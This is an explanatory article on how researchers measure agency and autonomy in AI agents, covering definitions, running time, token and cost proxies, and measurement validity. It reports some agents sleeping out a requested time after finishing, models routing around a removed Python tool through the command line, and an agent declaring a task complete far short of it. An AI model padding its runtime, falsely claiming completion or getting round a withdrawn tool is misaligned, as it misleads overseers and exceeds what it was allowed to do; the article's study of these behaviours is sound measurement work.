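# How to measure the degree of agency in AI systems

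## Agency, autonomy and capability

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, observes the results and chooses its next action. Agents now write and repair software, handle customer requests, search the web and direct other agents, in some cases for hours without human intervention. Agency is a matter of degree, and researchers and companies have proposed several ways to measure it. Some measures track how long an agent works without help, how much computation it uses, how often it acts on the results of its own actions, or how often a person intervenes. Others estimate the length of task it can finish, assign it a level of autonomy, or calculate how well a goal explains its behaviour. Two of these measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, often because they measure different properties. Agency, autonomy and capability are separate properties, but people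 confuse them in everyday talk of "autonomous agents".

### An agent at work

Suppose an online shop's monthly sales report leaves out the last day of each month. A developer types one sentence asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find and fix the fault. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next. The system has two parts. The *model* is a trained neural network that takes in and produces text as *tokens*, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, typically a word or a piece of one. The *scaffold*, which Bolin calls a harness, is the ordinary software around the model.

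The scaffold assembles a prompt from the available tools, the folders in which the agent may write, rules on when to ask the developer for permission, and finally the developer's sentence. The model replies with either a message for the developer or a *tool call*, a request to run a program, fetch information or change something outside the model. Here the first call might list the project's files. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In further rounds, the model opens the report's code, runs the tests, changes a "before" to an "up to and including", and runs the tests again. When the model replies with a message and no tool call, the *turn* ends and the developer has control again. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. It can also end early if the agent asks a question or the developer interrupts.

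If the developer switches the approval mode partway through a task from "ask me before every command" to "go ahead", the scaffold appends a message with the new rules. The model stays the same and the agent gains no new skills, but it now works without asking for approval.

### Three properties

*Agency* is the broad property of pursuing goals by acting on the world. It comes in degrees and has several components. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), most definitions roughly share this view but differ in how much intention, purpose and independence they require. *Autonomy*, one of the components, is the degree to which a system acts without human direction or involvement. *Capability* is how well a system performs tasks, whether or not people let it work alone.

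Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. A very strong model running under that default has high capability but almost no autonomy. By contrast, a twenty-line script that deletes old log files at two o'clock every morning can run for six years without human involvement. It can do only one thing, however, and would keep emptying the folder even if someone moved the accounts there.

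People can set an agent's autonomy, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats it as a design decision for developers. In practice, though, autonomy is not fully separate from capability. Developers tend to give more reliable models more autonomy, and few will leave an agent unsupervised for long if it breaks the program on every third edit.

### From "agent" to "agenticness"

The word "agent" has never had a settled meaning in computer science. Traditionally it covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, and *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that a thermostat would qualify. Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term", and Bent (2025) takes up their warning in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*.

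Much recent work starts from a definition that OpenAI published in 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, saw no clear line between agents and other AI systems. They defined "agenticness" instead, as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision", and split it into four components:

- Goal complexity: how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve.
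- Environmental complexity: a program that plays any board game expertly has more of this than one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability: how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff beat rule-based systems here.
- Independent execution: how reliably the system achieves its goals with little human intervention, as a car does when it can drive itself under certain conditions.

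Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from consciousness and from performance on any given task. But agenticness is only partly separate from performance, because a system that fails at hard goals scores low on goal complexity however much freedom it has. All four components concern what a system *can* do, so the coding agent's score stays the same when the developer turns approvals back on.

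*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts the existing tests of agents under five dimensions from an earlier paper by Bent. The earlier paper gives each dimension three levels (threshold, intermediate and advanced) and rates some familiar systems on them.

| Dimension | What it covers | Robot vacuum cleaner | AI personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Understanding the surroundings and changing them | Threshold | Intermediate |
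| Learning and adaptation | Improving performance and modifying behaviour | Weakest dimension; no improvement with experience | Threshold |
| Autonomy | Operating without outside guidance | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Forming, understanding and achieving objectives | Threshold | Intermediate |
| Temporal coherence | Staying consistent in memory, context and intent | Intermediate | Intermediate |

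Bent offers these ratings as illustrations, based on documentation and not on tests. The vacuum cleaner and the assistant have the same autonomy rating, so a ranking by autonomy alone would not separate them. The vacuum cleaner gets its rating because it runs unattended and returns to its charger when the battery is low. The assistant books travel and makes phone calls, but it must check with the user before significant decisions.

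Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities, including representation, planning, learning and autonomy, which they define as the ability to exercise the other six without outside control. On that view, a system can be autonomous only in exercising its other capacities, and the log script has few of them. They would give each system an "agential profile" instead of a place in a single ranking.

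Some definitions make autonomy less central. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) proposes a definition based on business use, in which autonomy is not the main distinguishing feature. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) stresses persistence, meaning that the system keeps pursuing a goal and works out its actions as it goes, in an environment that includes people and is not fully specified. Companies' definitions also differ. Lassiter and Bent note that OpenAI describes agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's description centres on the model directing its own process and use of tools. An agent that plans every step itself but asks before taking each one fits Anthropic's description well and OpenAI's rather poorly.

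### Could, permitted, does

A claim that a coding agent is "highly autonomous" may be about what it *could* do without human intervention, what it is *permitted* to do alone, or what it *does* alone when people use it. These three claims require different evidence.

Tests provide evidence of what a system could do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sets agents tasks to complete without human help. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model current at the start of 2026, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

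Settings, contracts and law determine what a system is permitted to do, and an inspector can often find these permissions in the configuration. They may differ from tool to tool. Bolin explains that in Codex, the restrictions on files and network access apply only to the built-in tool for running commands, and tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

Measuring what a system does requires records of real use. Anthropic collected such records for Claude Code and found that the median turn lasted around 45 seconds in the months up to early 2026. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes.

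Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. The better evidence for this is that the longest turns grew smoothly over several months, with no jump when a new model came out. That looks more like users and products changing than like models becoming more capable. The gap between five hours and 42 minutes does not show an overhang, and Anthropic warns against comparing the figures directly. The five hours are how long a human would take on the task, and the 42 minutes are how long the agent ran, so a fast agent could finish a five-hour job in twenty minutes without anyone having restricted its autonomy.

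An AI system can have more of agency, autonomy or capability than of the other two. When the coding agent needs approval to act, it is able to do more than it is allowed to do alone. When it doesn't need approval, it may still do less alone than it is allowed to, for example by stopping to ask which of two repairs the developer prefers. The worrying case is a system that is allowed to do things it can't do well. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant with authority to spend its user's money that is told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. An agent can also do more alone than anyone permitted if it finds a way around a restriction.

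Anthropic treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, not of a model, because it depends on the model's behaviour, the user's style of supervision and the design of the product. The claim that model A is more autonomous than model B is therefore incomplete without details of their deployments, unless it is about what the models are capable of doing. Even then, the comparison depends on the scaffold.

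### Proxies and construct validity

An engineer can measure an agent's energy use directly with a meter, but not its autonomy. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect measurement along these lines. Indirect measurement needs a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that people cannot measure directly. Running time is a proxy for autonomy, but Anthropic calls it an imperfect one because a faster model finishes the same work sooner, which reduces the running time even if people intervene no more than before.

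*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure tracks what its makers claim it tracks. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to check it, three of which bear on autonomy. A measure has content validity if it covers the whole property. Running time doesn't fully cover autonomy because it leaves out who chose the goal. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same property, so systems that run longer should also need less help. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't depend on different properties, such as chip speed.

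Some measures fail these checks in practice. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). One of them, BBQ-accuracy, is supposed to measure bias, but its ranking of models correlates more strongly with rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks. A good score may therefore mostly reflect good reasoning. A measure of autonomy that rose and fell with capability would have the same problem.

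Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers give "agentic capabilities" as an example of a composite of several sub-abilities, and they recommend measuring the parts of a composite separately.

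### What kind of scale

Even a valid measure can mislead if someone does the wrong arithmetic with its values. Perrier uses Stevens's standard classification of scales, which depends on how far one can relabel the values without losing information. A *nominal* scale only sorts things into categories. For example, Bent's entry test counts a system as an agent if it has a measurable effect on its environment, pursues goals and keeps track of the state of its surroundings. An *ordinal* scale ranks things, and any relabelling that preserves the order preserves the information. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between values represent equal differences in the quantity measured, and only relabellings of the form *ax* + *b* (with *a* positive) preserve the information. A *ratio* scale, such as minutes, tokens or kilowatt-hours, also has a true zero, so only relabellings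 of the form *ax* do.

Levels of autonomy are ordinal, so averaging them is risky. If agent A works at level 1 on one task and level 5 on another, while agent B works at levels 3 and 4, their averages are 3 and 3.5, and B looks more autonomous. If the five levels are instead numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps their order, the averages become 8.5 and 6, and A looks more autonomous. Anthropic used Claude to score the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10, and it cautions that the scores are more useful for comparing actions than individually. It also averages the scores over groups of similar actions, which treats the steps between scores as equal.

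Switching to minutes does not solve this problem. An agent that runs for forty minutes is not necessarily twice as autonomous as one that runs for twenty, because autonomy may not have a ratio scale even though the proxy, running time, does. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a similar dispute over ability scores estimated from test results, where some researchers hold that any order-preserving transformation of the scores gives an equally valid model.

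It may not be possible even to rank systems by agency as a whole. A single scale requires that for any two systems, one has at least as much agency as the other. Perrier doubts that this holds for capability, since one system is often better at some tasks and worse at others. The log script has more autonomy than the closely supervised coding agent but ranks below it on nearly everything else. Giving each system a single score requires choosing weights for the components, and those weights will determine which system ranks higher.

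### Who needs the number

Shavit and colleagues divide responsibility for an agent among the developer of the model, the deployer who builds the system around it, and the user. A model developer mostly wants to know what the next model could do alone. A deployer has to use that information to decide what the agent may do, and then needs records of use to check whether those permissions were sensible. Anthropic urges developers to invest in monitoring how agents are used, because tests before release cannot show how people will supervise an agent.

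Evaluators need results they can compare. Lassiter and Bent observe that "agent" may refer to a system that calls tools, one that pursues a long-term objective independently, or one that adapts over time, and these systems need different tests.

Regulators might tie licences or oversight rules to a threshold, which would require a measure reliable enough for that purpose. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. Public benchmarks are so far a poor basis for such rules. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the categories of the European Union's AI Act and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Anthropic, which sells agents and has a stake in such rules, argues against requiring human approval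 of every action. It favours rules that focus on whether people can monitor agents and step in.

Users have to decide how much to delegate to an agent and when to take back control. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from the agent. Some hesitated to give it instructions at all because they could not tell how far it would go.

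## Running time without human input

Running time is how long an agent works without human input, measured in clock time. It is probably the easiest measure of autonomy to understand, and companies quote it often. But two analysts with the same log can get very different figures, because they have to decide what starts the clock, what stops it and whether to count time spent waiting.

### Starting and stopping the clock

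Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use measures how long each Claude Code turn lasts. Suppose the developer with the faulty sales report sends a request at 10:00. The agent asks at 10:04 which of two repairs to make, the developer answers at 10:30, and the agent finishes at 10:36. This counts as one turn of four minutes and another of six, excluding the 26 minutes the agent spent waiting for an answer.

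Permission prompts are harder to classify. An agent waiting for approval to run a command has not finished its task, and it resumes as soon as the user approves. But an approval is human input, so strictly speaking each one should start a new stretch. If approvals don't restart the timer, a closely supervised agent will appear to have worked alone for a long time.

Input can also come from other software. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which AI agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before completing a first draft. The agents stopped several times, mostly because they had reached usage limits, and a separate managing agent restarted them with fixed messages. The only human actions were to set an access key and open the terminal. By the definition above, the restarts do not end the measured time, because no person gave any input.

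### Elapsed time, active time and agent-hours

*Elapsed time*, or wall-clock time, is the difference between two readings of a clock. *Active time* leaves out some or all of the waiting. *Agent-hours* are the total hours worked by all agents, even if they worked at the same time.

There is no standard rule for which waiting time to exclude. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that runs measurements on quantum devices in a cryostat. It counts time as active while a measurement is running, but not while the agent is idle and waiting for the operator or for a service outage to end. In one session, the agent stopped because of an unexpected current leak and waited 11.4 hours for the operator to decide what to do about it. Those hours count toward elapsed time but not active time.

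In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues at OpenAI count gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses as running time. They exclude longer gaps, which often mean that the agent was paused or waiting for its user. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, reports both elapsed and active minutes for Claude Code. A minute counts as active if the program sent at least one signal during it.

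| Measure | Waiting for a tool | Waiting for a person | Parallel agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, turn duration | Counts | A question ends the turn | Subagents add no time |
| jellyfishresearch, active minutes | Counts only in minutes with a signal | Human input ends the turn | Each session has its own clock |
| Gomez and colleagues, active time | Counts | Does not count | One agent per session |
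| Johnston and colleagues, daily runtime | Counts if the gap is 30 minutes or less | Counts within a turn if the gap is 30 minutes or less | Overlapping turns add up |

Agent-hours can far exceed elapsed time. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports the result of a search of DNA databases by about 950 Claude agents over 21 hours. The search took at most about 950 × 21 = 19,950 agent-hours, a total it reached only if every agent started at once and worked to the end. A single agent would need more than two years to accumulate that many hours, but no agent in this search ran for more than 21 hours. Dividing agent-hours by elapsed hours gives the average number of agents at work, so if the true total were 10,000 agent-hours, an average of about 476 agents would have been working at a time.

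It is also unclear how much human input there was during the 21 hours. Anthropic said that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". CNN reported in October 2026 that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Any guidance given during the search, rather than before it started, would divide the 21 hours into shorter periods without human input.

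Some scores combine the two quantities. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026) proposes an "autonomy multiplier" for organisations, equal to 1 + γ ln(1 + *U*), where γ is a constant and *U* is a weighted sum of active run hours and agent turns over all runs. The logarithm keeps very long runs from dominating. If each hour has a weight of 1 and turns have none, a 20-hour run adds only about 4.4 times as much as a one-hour run. But because the addition comes before the logarithm, twenty agents that each run for an hour score the same as one agent that runs for twenty, other things being equal. The multiplier may therefore be a fine measure of how much AI an organisation uses, but it doesn't measure how long any agent ran unattended, which differs by a factor of twenty between these two cases.

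The computing time used by an agent's tools is a separate measure from the time the agent itself runs, so adding the two would make no sense. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, some runs had a limit of 48 elapsed hours but could use up to 12,500 GPU hours for specialised design tools.

### Turn durations in Claude Code

Anthropic's February study used data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, and from the company's public API, through which customers connect their own software to Claude. The API data covers thousands of different deployments, but Anthropic sees only separate requests there and cannot reliably join them into sessions, so it could not time those agents. In Claude Code, it can follow a session from beginning to end. All the turn durations therefore come from interactive Claude Code sessions, most of which are software work.

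The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this figure stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It declined somewhat from mid-January and was about 42 minutes when the study came out.

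Anthropic concentrates on this tail because the longest turns are the most informative about the most ambitious uses. The median mostly reflects small requests. It may also have stayed low even if experienced users were delegating more, because the number of users was growing fast and new users tend to give the agent less freedom.

A turn can be long without being ambitious. When jellyfishresearch looked at a small sample of the longest turns in its own data, it found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. Another was running a scheduled check every ten minutes and producing nothing. Because the figure depends on the longest one in a thousand turns, a few such cases would be enough to change it.

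### Is there a deployment overhang?

The main evidence for a deployment overhang, or unused autonomy, is the smooth rise in the longest turns. If the models' abilities limited those turns, durations should stay level between releases and jump at each one. If a model ran for 30 minutes in its second week after release and 40 in its eighth, it could presumably have run for 40 in the second week too, so something other than its ability kept the earlier turns short. Anthropic suggests that turns grew longer because users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks, and because the product improved.

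This reasoning has weaknesses. Anthropic plots a seven-day rolling average, which turns a one-day jump into a week-long slope, and users who switch models gradually would smooth the jump further. Improvements to the scaffold also raise what the whole system can do, even when the model stays the same. An increase between releases could therefore partly reflect greater capability.

The results are less clear when separated by model. jellyfishresearch found that the 99.9th percentile of run length for Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between roughly 70 and 100 minutes in spring 2026. For its successor, Opus 4.7, it started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. jellyfishresearch concludes that the new model lengthened runs, but 90 minutes is within the old model's range. People who try a new model in its first weeks are also unlikely to be typical users,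 so the peak may reflect enthusiasts testing the model more than a lasting change.

A bigger problem is that a system can run for longer without doing the work well enough to handle more autonomy. Anthropic has some evidence about work quality from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while they intervened less often. But Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. Anthropic also released new models during those months, so the improvement could come from better models rather than from unused abilities in earlier ones.

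A direct test would need an estimate of how long a system *could* run before its work became unacceptable. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) defines such a quantity, "autonomy time", as the expected time a group of agents can operate without intervention before quality falls below a set minimum. It models quality σ as drifting downwards with random fluctuations:

dσ = −μ d*t* + ν d*W*

Here μ is the rate of decline, ν is the size of the fluctuations and *W* is a standard random walk in continuous time. With a constant decline, the average time to reach the minimum is the starting margin divided by μ. A system that starts 0.10 above the minimum and loses 0.02 a day runs for five days on average. In real deployments, quality may not decline so regularly, and someone has to measure it. An autonomy time much longer than the turns people allow would be good evidence of an overhang, while a shorter one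 would mean that people leave the agent alone for too long.

My reading of the February evidence is narrower than Anthropic's.

Model releases alone do not explain how long people let agents run. The decline in run times after mid-January is further evidence of this, since the models had not become less capable.

### Later figures from 2026

*Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, February 2026) describes an experiment in which Choi gave OpenAI's Codex an empty project, full access and the job of building a design tool. Codex ran for about 25 hours without interruption, 2,000 times as long as the median Claude Code turn. This is evidence of what an agent could do, but not of typical behavior.

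OpenAI's figures for June are daily totals per user. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee who used Codex on 11 June had turns running for a total of 2.5 hours that day, which could mean one long run or 200 turns of 45 seconds. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents each running for 24 hours. Nearly 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point in the week. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never ran more than one at a time.

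The newest figure from a developer is also in agent-hours. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that by August, interactive agents at the company were running six hours for every hour employees worked. For someone who works 40 hours a week, that ratio means 240 agent-hours, equivalent to six agents running throughout the working day. It doesn't show how long each agent ran between human inputs.

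Such a total may also be much larger if it includes waiting. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that about 80% of interactive session time was spent waiting for human input. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead attributes 80% of session *delays* to such waiting, which could be true even if there was very little waiting overall. If the Korean summary is right and the 6-to-1 ratio included waiting, the ratio for time actually worked would be only 1.2 to 1.

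METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* distinguishes a time horizon from the time an agent can act autonomously, so none of these figures is a time horizon. The two are often confused. For example, jellyfishresearch uses METR's trend to predict how long agents will run.

### Same autonomy, different times

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents the same 222 tasks with no time limit and let each decide when it was done. The median run lasted 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. All three worked without human steering, so Fable's longer runs don't make it twice as autonomous as Sol.

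Speed is one reason for such differences. Anthropic notes that a fast version of Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as quickly as the regular one. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on producing output would shrink to 18 minutes. If 30 of the 45 minutes were spent running tests, the turn would shrink only to 36 minutes, because a faster model doesn't make the tests run faster.

Subagents, which a main agent starts to handle parts of its task, also shorten turns. Suppose a job takes 12 minutes of planning and 48 minutes of checks. If four subagents share the checks equally, the job takes 24 minutes, with the same total hour of agent work and no more supervision. But users may respond by setting bigger jobs. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by a developer writing as rulestack, describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours with 22 long-lived agents working in parallel.

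Harder tasks tend to lengthen turns, and a changing user base can move the figures in either direction. If users run 100,000 turns in a week, of which 100 last more than 45 minutes and another 100 last between 30 and 45, the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If newcomers then add 100,000 turns, all under 30 minutes, the longest 0.1% grows from 100 turns to 200 and the percentile falls to 30 minutes, even though the original users changed nothing. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which Anthropic gives as a possible reason for the decline. Another is that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

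A shorter run can also mean that the agent did too little. Two of the sessions that Gomez and colleagues ran without the laboratory's written guidance took about four active hours, while two with the guidance took 13 and 14. An expert judged that the short sessions either needed new measurements or did not answer the question.

### An hour spent waiting for a compiler

Suppose an agent edits a large program for four minutes, waits 52 minutes for a compiler to turn the code into a runnable program, and spends four minutes checking the result. The elapsed time is an hour. *HERA* counts the time when tools are running, so its active time is also an hour. Under OpenAI's rule, the 52-minute gap is too long to count, so the active time is eight minutes. If the agent compiled the program in two stages of 26 minutes each, OpenAI's rule would count both gaps and the active time would be an hour.

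A compiler four times as fast would cut the hour-long turn to 21 minutes without changing any of the agent's decisions, so the turn's length is poor evidence of how much the agent decided for itself. It does accurately measure how long the developer left the agent alone. Time spent waiting for the compiler belongs in that measure, because if the agent had made a bad edit in the first four minutes, the developer would not have found out until the hour was up.

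Agents can also stretch their work to fill a requested time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for the whole of a stated period, and the longest period requested for each task was typically 16 times the shortest. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 of those on-time runs, all on tasks that involved using tools. In 11, the agent was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which may have been useful. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and then issued a command to sleep until the time was up.

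Some agents will run for a long time simply because they are asked to. When asked for its longest runs, Astra worked about 12 times as long as when asked for its shortest, but its score improved on only 23% of tasks. Extra time does sometimes help. On one computer-use task, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

### How much can happen before a person looks

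Running time measures how long a system goes without human direction, and therefore how much it can do before anyone corrects it. An agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds makes 270 of them in a 45-minute turn. At that rate, 950 agents would make 342,000 calls in an hour. Elapsed time determines how late a correction may come, and agent-hours roughly indicate how much work may need correcting.

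Time without input only approximates time without attention. A developer may watch an entire turn and see no reason to step in, while others may not look closely even when a turn ends. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A person can therefore answer an agent's question, which resets the measured time, without having checked the previous hour's work.

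How much an agent does is also a poor guide to how much harm it causes. An agent with the right permissions can delete a customer database within an ordinary 45-second turn. The cryostat agent did nothing for 11.4 hours because it had stopped to ask whether it was safe to continue.

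## Compute, tokens and cost

*Compute* is the amount of calculation a system does. Unlike running time, it doesn't depend on how fast the hardware is. People measure it in tokens, arithmetic operations or money, and the choice of unit can change which of two runs looks bigger.

### Counting tokens

Each time an agent queries its model, the scaffold sends the whole history again, so the model reads the early parts of a session many times. Suppose a coding agent starts from a 10,000-token prompt and works for 50 rounds. In each round, the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500. By the end, the model has written 25,000 tokens and the session contains about 110,000 tokens of distinct text, but the input adds up to 2.95 million tokens. Over a long session, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

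Researchers differ on which of these tokens to count. *IterResearch* (2025) counts only the tokens its research agent generates, not the web pages and search results its tools return. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts input, output and reasoning tokens together. The session above used 25,000 tokens by the first rule and 2.975 million by the second, 119 times as many.

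Most of an agent's tokens are input. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 software repairs and found that an average repair used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. Providers often store the processed form of earlier text in a *cache* and charge much less for reusing it. In their study, cached input was still the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every stage of the work.

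### From tokens to operations and money

A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. For each token, a model multiplies each of its active parameters (the learned numbers that it uses for that token) by another number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

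Processing one million tokens with 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The calculation counts only active parameters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

The rule leaves out caching, which can greatly reduce computation. If the supplier reprocesses the whole history in every round, the 50-round session takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations on this model. If it caches everything it can, the session takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁶, or 27 times fewer. The rule also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. In a model of this size with 80 layers, each handling vectors of 10,000 numbers, full attention doubles the operations needed for a token once about 60,000 others precede it. It also excludes computation by the agent's tools, such as an hour of compiling. Outsiders often can't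 apply the rule, because many leading developers don't publish parameter counts.

Money can measure tokens, rented hardware and salaries in one unit, but the total depends on prices. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 and $0.40. A run with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $22.50 on the first and $0.14 on the second. Prices also change over time. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release, so an identical run then cost a fifth as much.

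### The case for compute

Unlike agent-hours, token counts don't depend on chip speed, even when added up across parallel agents. Ten agents that use two million tokens each use 20 million in total. Tokens are also easy to log. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), they were the only quantity the agent software recorded automatically.

The best argument for measuring compute is that it limits how much a system can do. An agent that spends at least 500 tokens on each tool call can make no more than 2,000 calls with a million tokens, however long it runs. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, a model called Flash-Next had a budget of 115,000 output tokens and passed only 1 of 48 runs in which it had to build something, typically because it used up the budget before writing anything. When the researchers doubled the enforced budget on two tasks but left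 the old figure in the instructions, the model passed 4 of 4 runs, up from 1 of 8.

Harder work also seems to need more tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, that minimum rose with the time a skilled person would need for the task. AISI estimates that one simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

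Bai and colleagues found a much weaker link between human time and token use. Of the repairs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour. The two results are compatible because Bai and colleagues averaged over all runs, including wasteful ones, and nearly all their tasks were short, whereas AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens and covered a much wider range of task lengths. Human time predicts the minimum number of tokens an agent needs better than the number it actually uses.

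A budget is only an upper limit. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave its agents five million tokens each, and in 39 of 60 runs the agent declared the task complete and stopped by itself. One of these agents found only 49 of the millions of items it had to process, and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

### Waste raises the score

Compute is an input. If it measured agency, an agent could become more agentic by reading the same file four times.

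Bai and colleagues found that some models used far more tokens than others even on the 230 repairs that all eight models solved at least once, so harder tasks don't explain the gap. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens overall and had the lowest accuracy. For Kimi-K2 and two other models with high token use, around half of the file operations repeated an earlier one on the same file. All the models used more tokens on the 100 repairs that none of them solved, but the increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Ranking these models by compute would put the least accurate one first, largely because it kept working without making progress.

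A measure of agency based on token use can rise when an agent loses a tool, even though the agent then has, if anything, fewer ways to act. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested two unnamed models on hacking puzzles. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, token use on one set of puzzles rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other, while success rates fell. The models sometimes called the missing tool anyway, and they often found a roundabout way to run Python through the command line.

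A better scaffold can help an agent succeed more often while using fewer tokens. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) divides an agent's work among a manager, an executor and an auditor. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, this scaffold succeeded more often than the baseline and used 24% fewer tokens. On another benchmark, it used 2.3 times as many tokens as the baseline.

Token counts from single runs are also noisy. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that token use typically varied by a factor of 1.34 when an agent repeated an identical coding task, and Bai and colleagues found differences of up to 30 times in extreme cases. A 20% difference between two agents on one run therefore doesn't show that one generally uses more tokens than the other.

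### What a larger budget buys

Compute would be a better proxy if more of it reliably led to more finished work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a good place to check this because it reports both cost and accuracy. For the leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. By the time *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) collected the leaderboard's data, additions had raised the total cost to about $46,000.

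For each benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues draw a *Pareto frontier*, the line formed by the agents with the best accuracy at a given cost. The most expensive agent was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. On a web-navigation benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, but their scores differed by only two percentage points. Using tokens instead of dollars also changes the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it in one benchmark by dollar cost and in three by token count.

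Raising the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning text a model generates before acting, gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Yet on six of the nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. These results are compatible because a stronger model may use more tokens than a weaker one without gaining much from a higher effort setting.

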